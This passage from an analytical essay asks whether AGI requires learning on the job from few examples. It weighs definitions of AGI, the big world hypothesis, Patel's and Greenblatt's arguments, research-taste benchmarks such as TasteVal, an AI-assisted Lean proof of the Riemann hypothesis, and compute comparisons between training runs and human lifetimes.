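However, this comparison leaves out the enormous computation used to train Fable, and the estimate for the brain is very uncertain. Fable's training data may also have included guides to *FireRed*, a popular game from 2004, so it's hard to tell how much it learned while playing. The author tried to avoid this problem with a harder forecast about *Slay the Spire 2*, a newer card game, giving AI a 20% chance of matching a top player who had 50 hours of practice, given similar practice and no guides in its training. By August 13 that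 hadn't happened. Agents in one project, using a harness built for the game, won six of ten runs at the basic difficulty but none of 21 at a level two steps harder. They may have had less practice than the person in the forecast, though the author doubts that more would have been enough.

The gap was larger in work outside games. In the same review, the author judged that AI was nowhere near organizing a typical wedding for 100 guests, which takes months of dealing with caterers, photographers and changing plans. The main reasons were poor reliability and judgment, so the example doesn't show that slow learning was the cause. But no published test has followed an AI and a person through six months of the same job, so there is no good evidence that AI learns at a human rate over that period.

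### The robotics prediction

Douglas's robotics prediction has held up better. Robots made faster progress on Benjie Holson's household challenges than Holson himself had expected.

They had mostly learned by teleoperation, though, so their success doesn't mean that they could learn on the job. The home deployments Douglas expected are also a modest goal, since a company can test a robot in a home long before it is good enough to sell. Weave's robots already have paying customers, but they work in a laundromat rather than homes.

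## Is learning from few examples a requirement for AGI?

Amodei's ten million copies of a Nobel-winning biologist who could never read another textbook would be AGI by some definitions, but not by those that require the ability to learn.

### Definitions of AGI

Early definitions of AGI included learning. In the 1997 paper that first used the term, quoted by Burnell and colleagues, Mark Gubrud described systems that can "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". The definition in a 2007 book, *Artificial General Intelligence*, required systems to be able to learn to solve problems they didn't know about when they were created.

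Definitions based on economic output usually don't include learning. Patel would call a system AGI if it could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered a different standard, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. The biologists would meet the profit standard if they discovered enough valuable drugs. Under such definitions, AGI has to learn from few examples only if doing the work or earning the money requires it, which is an empirical question.

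Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, object to the profit standard because narrow technologies such as the iPhone also generate billions. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. They measure this with ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, which includes recalling the name of someone met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Working out a rule from a few examples comes under reasoning, where the relevant tests are worth 5 points, of which GPT-5 got 2.

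A biologist who couldn't store new memories but was perfect at everything else would score 90%, which makes the problem look small. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI system with the same gap would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescored their results with averages that give more weight to weaknesses. One is the geometric mean, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so it is zero if any score is zero. With nine scores of 100% and one of 1%, the ordinary average is about 90%, but the geometric mean is 63%.

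It is unclear how the zeros for memory would change today. ChatGPT can now recall many facts from earlier conversations, so it would probably earn some of the points if testers looked only at its answers. But Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and document searches "capability contortions" that hide the lack of a real memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition is also ambiguous about whether a system passes if it performs well only when someone prompts it. This matters for learning on the job, because an editor wants an assistant to apply last week's correction without a reminder, which one of the memory tests does require.

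Burnell and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind framework that includes learning and memory among ten faculties, and they deliberately ignore how a system achieves them. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and compare it with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would consider it a significant weakness if a system fell below the median person in learning, and they expect such a system to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. But they say researchers still have to show how a weakness in each faculty affects practical work.

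Chollet's definition goes furthest, since it treats intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

| Basis of the definition | Is learning part of the meaning? | Could a system with frozen weights pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic output | No | Yes, if it earns or automates enough |
| Breadth of ability | Yes, for at least a tenth of the score | Unclear, because notes may not count |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes, through two of ten faculties | Yes, if its notes and context work well enough |
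| Efficiency of learning | Yes, it is the main measure | Yes, if it learns efficiently in context |

None of these definitions limits how many examples an AI can use to learn something. Comparing AI with people implies a limit, though, because people can often remember a colleague's name after hearing it once.

### Is the world too big to learn in advance?

If AGI means AI that can do people's work, the most general argument that it must keep learning is the big world hypothesis. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents. An agent can therefore only approximate the world roughly. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep learning as it moves around.

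Suppose there are 1,000 offices with different working habits, and an agent can remember only ten. If it learns ten offices before deployment and then stops learning, it has a 1% chance of knowing the office it is sent to. An agent with the same memory that keeps learning could forget one of its ten offices and learn the new one, so it would do much better even if no office ever changed its habits.

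*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes building artificial environments of this kind, where extra capacity would always be useful and the best possible agent with limited capacity would never stop learning. The paper measures success by average error over an unlimited future, and divides that error into two parts that closely resemble forgetting and loss of plasticity. Such a simulator could help researchers compare learning methods, but it wouldn't show how much of a real job has these properties.

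The hypothesis also implies that an agent must learn quickly enough to use what it learns before it moves on. If an agent needs k examples to learn an office's habits and handles n tasks before it leaves, it works without that knowledge for roughly k/n of the time. With 1,000 tasks and 50 examples, that is 5%. If it needs 5,000 examples, it will leave before it has learned the habits. An agent that stays longer can learn more slowly, so the argument doesn't require an agent to learn as efficiently as a human in every setting.

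The investor Sonya Huang objected to Sutton and Javed that developers can generate unlimited artificial data, and that some self-driving car companies have trained their systems mainly in simulation. Sutton answered that any simulation is tiny compared with the world and will be wrong in ways that matter, for example about what is going on in another person's mind. Javed pointed out that engineers have to build the simulator, notice where it differs from real roads and correct it. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator from experience.

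Javed's reply shows that the method is expensive, but the cars show that it can work when the task is valuable enough. It might become much cheaper if AI took over the engineers' work. The big world hypothesis is most convincing for details specific to one workplace, which nobody could have simulated. Even there, it shows only that an agent needs to take in new information, which a model could do by reading an office's handbook in its context window. Sutton doesn't accept that as real learning, because the weights never change.

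### Patel's dilemma

Patel reaches a similar conclusion from how AI companies spend their money. They pay to teach models particular software, which he argues is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do. If they won't, he argues, AGI is not close. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this training to the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers wrote specialists' reasoning into software by hand. Companies now pay specialists to produce examples instead, and Millidge thinks the need for so many suggests that models still lack the core of learning.

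Companies have commercial reasons to sell a useful model this year, and Patel's own forecast gives another reason to doubt the dilemma. He expects continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning did after GPT-3, and to reach human level five to ten years after the first versions. During that period, models could learn some things at work and still need training for others, so building in skills would make sense even if companies were making steady progress towards a human-like learner.

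The claim that AGI is not close without such a learner also depends on what AGI has to do. Patel argues that people do a hundred things a day that require judgment and local knowledge, and that these vary from worker to worker and day to day. He doesn't believe a fixed set of skills could automate even one whole job. This is a good reason to accept the claim if AGI means automating nearly all office jobs, but it has little bearing on the biologists or on an AI that only has to do research.

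Patel also doesn't think that better learning will be enough. He expects major progress on learning by 2030, with AI companies earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but he expects it to be clear by then that AGI requires something else too.

### One lesson for a million copies

An AI can learn inefficiently and still be cheap to teach, because all its copies can use the same lesson. Greenblatt called this "learn once deploy many" in his comment on Patel's June 2025 essay. Suppose it costs $1 million to train a model to prepare a certain kind of tax return, and $500 to teach a person. Training the model costs less per worker once there are more than 2,000 copies, and with a million copies it costs $1 each.

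The same arithmetic works badly for knowledge that only one company needs. If only one magazine credits agency photos but not staff photos, nobody will spend $1 million teaching a model that rule. Patel accepts that companies should teach models to use common tools, such as web browsers, once for everyone, but he thinks other people underestimate how much of a job consists of skills specific to one company.

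The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of a job is local. When Mowshowitz asked Claude Opus how much time people spend learning, it estimated about one hour for every two hours of work, with slightly less than half of that learning happening on the job. He thought this was reasonable. If it is right, training in advance could cover more than half of what people learn for work. But the estimate is a model's guess, and the part people learn on the job may be essential.

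Patel's view of shared learning also suggests a limit to how much there is to learn. He expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts the millionth would discover anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. If that's right, the general skills of consulting are limited enough to learn in advance, and the remaining difficulty is knowing each client.

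Frequent new models also make up for some of the learning that deployed ones can't do. If a company releases a model every four months, the average wait for a lesson that could go into the next one is two months, ignoring training time. That is about 3% of the life of a tax rule that lasts five years, but an advertising campaign that lasts six weeks will often be over before the new model arrives.

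Companies can also reorganize work around what AI does well. Mowshowitz argues that AI could transform the economy without continual learning, because people wouldn't give up on it just for not fitting "existing human-shaped holes". For example, a publisher might write down its rules more carefully and give the AI only the jobs those rules cover. That could be very profitable without meeting Patel's definition of AGI, since people would still do the other jobs.

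### Could AI researchers invent the missing ability?

Kokotajlo's forecast relies on another possibility, that AI automates AI research first and then discovers how to learn as efficiently as people do. In December 2025, Patel called a version of this idea very implausible, because a system without a child's basic ability to learn would have to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He also noted that AI companies were teaching models to make consultants' slides, a skill that AI researchers don't need.

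Hendrycks and colleagues say that "Recursive AI", their term for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without people, could arrive before or after AGI. Such a system might do excellent research while failing the memory tests in their definition of AGI.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on this question. It tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. Each of its eight tasks posed an open-ended problem in AI research, such as choosing data for pretraining. The model proposed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them on one processor, and the model used the results to decide what to try next, for up to 40 hours of processor time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and the study compared the models with the best expert on each task.

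Their main measure, a multiplier, is close to sample efficiency. If an expert needs 40 hours of experiments to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

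This weakens Patel's objection, because a model that can't learn a job over six months can still learn from experiments faster than specialists. But some of the advantage probably comes from what the model knew at the start. Better knowledge can lead to a better first experiment, which raises the multiplier just as faster learning does. Some evidence suggests that newer models also make better use of the later hours. In the last quarter of the time limit, 43% of runs with Claude Fable 5.1 improved their result, compared with 21% with GPT-5.

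Other results from the same study are less impressive:

- **Final quality.** The models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.
- **Judging evidence.** The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored smaller improvements. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.
- **Unclear goals.** When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, this could be due to chance, and the experts it was compared with had seen their scores.
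- **New ideas.** None of the 540 final solutions that the researchers classified contained a component that was new to the literature. However, none of the experts' solutions did either.

The tasks were also easy to score and needed only one processor, unlike much of the work at leading companies. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model to see what would happen if it also held for that work. The model's estimated chance that better research judgment alone would produce self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

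Models are weaker at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among people. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) similarly found that the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. People may learn to choose questions by watching over many years which projects succeed, which would fit Patel's account of what AI lacks. Or models may just need better training data for this skill.

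### What the Riemann proof shows about learning

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a much greater achievement than any TasteVal solution. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed Rubinstein's checks, including one with a second, independently written program.

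The result is hard to reconcile with Sutton's view that a system whose weights never change couldn't have PhD-level expertise. Developers normally freeze a model's weights at deployment, so Claude presumably carried what it worked out in October into November through its context, its files and Alpöge. Learning within a project, together with enormous knowledge from training, was enough for one of the hardest problems in mathematics.

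Alpöge also guided the general approach, so the proof doesn't show that Claude could have done the whole project alone. Mathematics is also a favorable subject for a model that can't learn on the job. Its definitions are the same everywhere, much of what a newcomer needs is in print, and Lean can reject a faulty step immediately. An editor's assistant who is told that an article has "lost something" has none of these advantages. The proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can do exceptional intellectual work without learning as people do, but weak evidence that it can do most jobs that way.

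### Greenblatt's 3,300 lifetimes

Greenblatt's estimates of the computation in a large training run and in a human lifetime differ by a factor of thousands:

10²⁷ ÷ (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

If a model learned as much from each operation as a person does, one training run could give it the equivalent of 3,300 lifetimes of learning. It could spend one lifetime on each of 3,300 professions, or many on the same one. More practice at one thing eventually helps less, but a single system with all that expertise would still be far more capable than any person.

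The estimate for the brain, which works out to about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second over 30 years, is very uncertain. If the true figure were 100 times higher, the training run would still equal 33 lifetimes of brain computation.

GPT-3 shows how inefficient training can be. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token:

6 × 175 billion weights × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations

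So GPT-3 used about as much computation as Greenblatt estimates for a human lifetime and read far more words than a child hears, yet it was far less capable than an adult. But at Greenblatt's estimated rate, a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations for each word the child hears, compared with about 10¹² per token for GPT-3. Much of the brain's computation goes into seeing and moving, so this isn't a fair measure of how people learn language. It does suggest that people may learn from few examples partly because they use more computation on each one.

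AI can similarly trade more thinking for fewer experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its estimated efficiency rose by 38% and its total cost by 53%. The estimate was uncertain enough that the extra thinking may not have helped at all. But across all the settings they tried, from low effort upwards, models that thought more needed fewer experiments.

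By the same calculation, a model using 10²⁷ operations could learn 1/3,300 as much from each operation as a person does and still match one lifetime of learning, provided it had enough examples. A model therefore doesn't need human efficiency to reach human-level skill in subjects with plentiful data, such as programming. Efficiency matters much more when the only teacher is an editor who makes ten corrections a week, because extra computation then helps only if the model can learn more from each correction.

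Patel expects an AI that learns on the job and shares its lessons between copies to become a superintelligence quite quickly, perhaps without better algorithms. Greenblatt replied that this could take longer if learning from few examples needs a lot of computation. For example, if learning from as few examples as a person does required 1,000 times as much computation as the brain uses, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would be enough for only about three lifetimes of learning.
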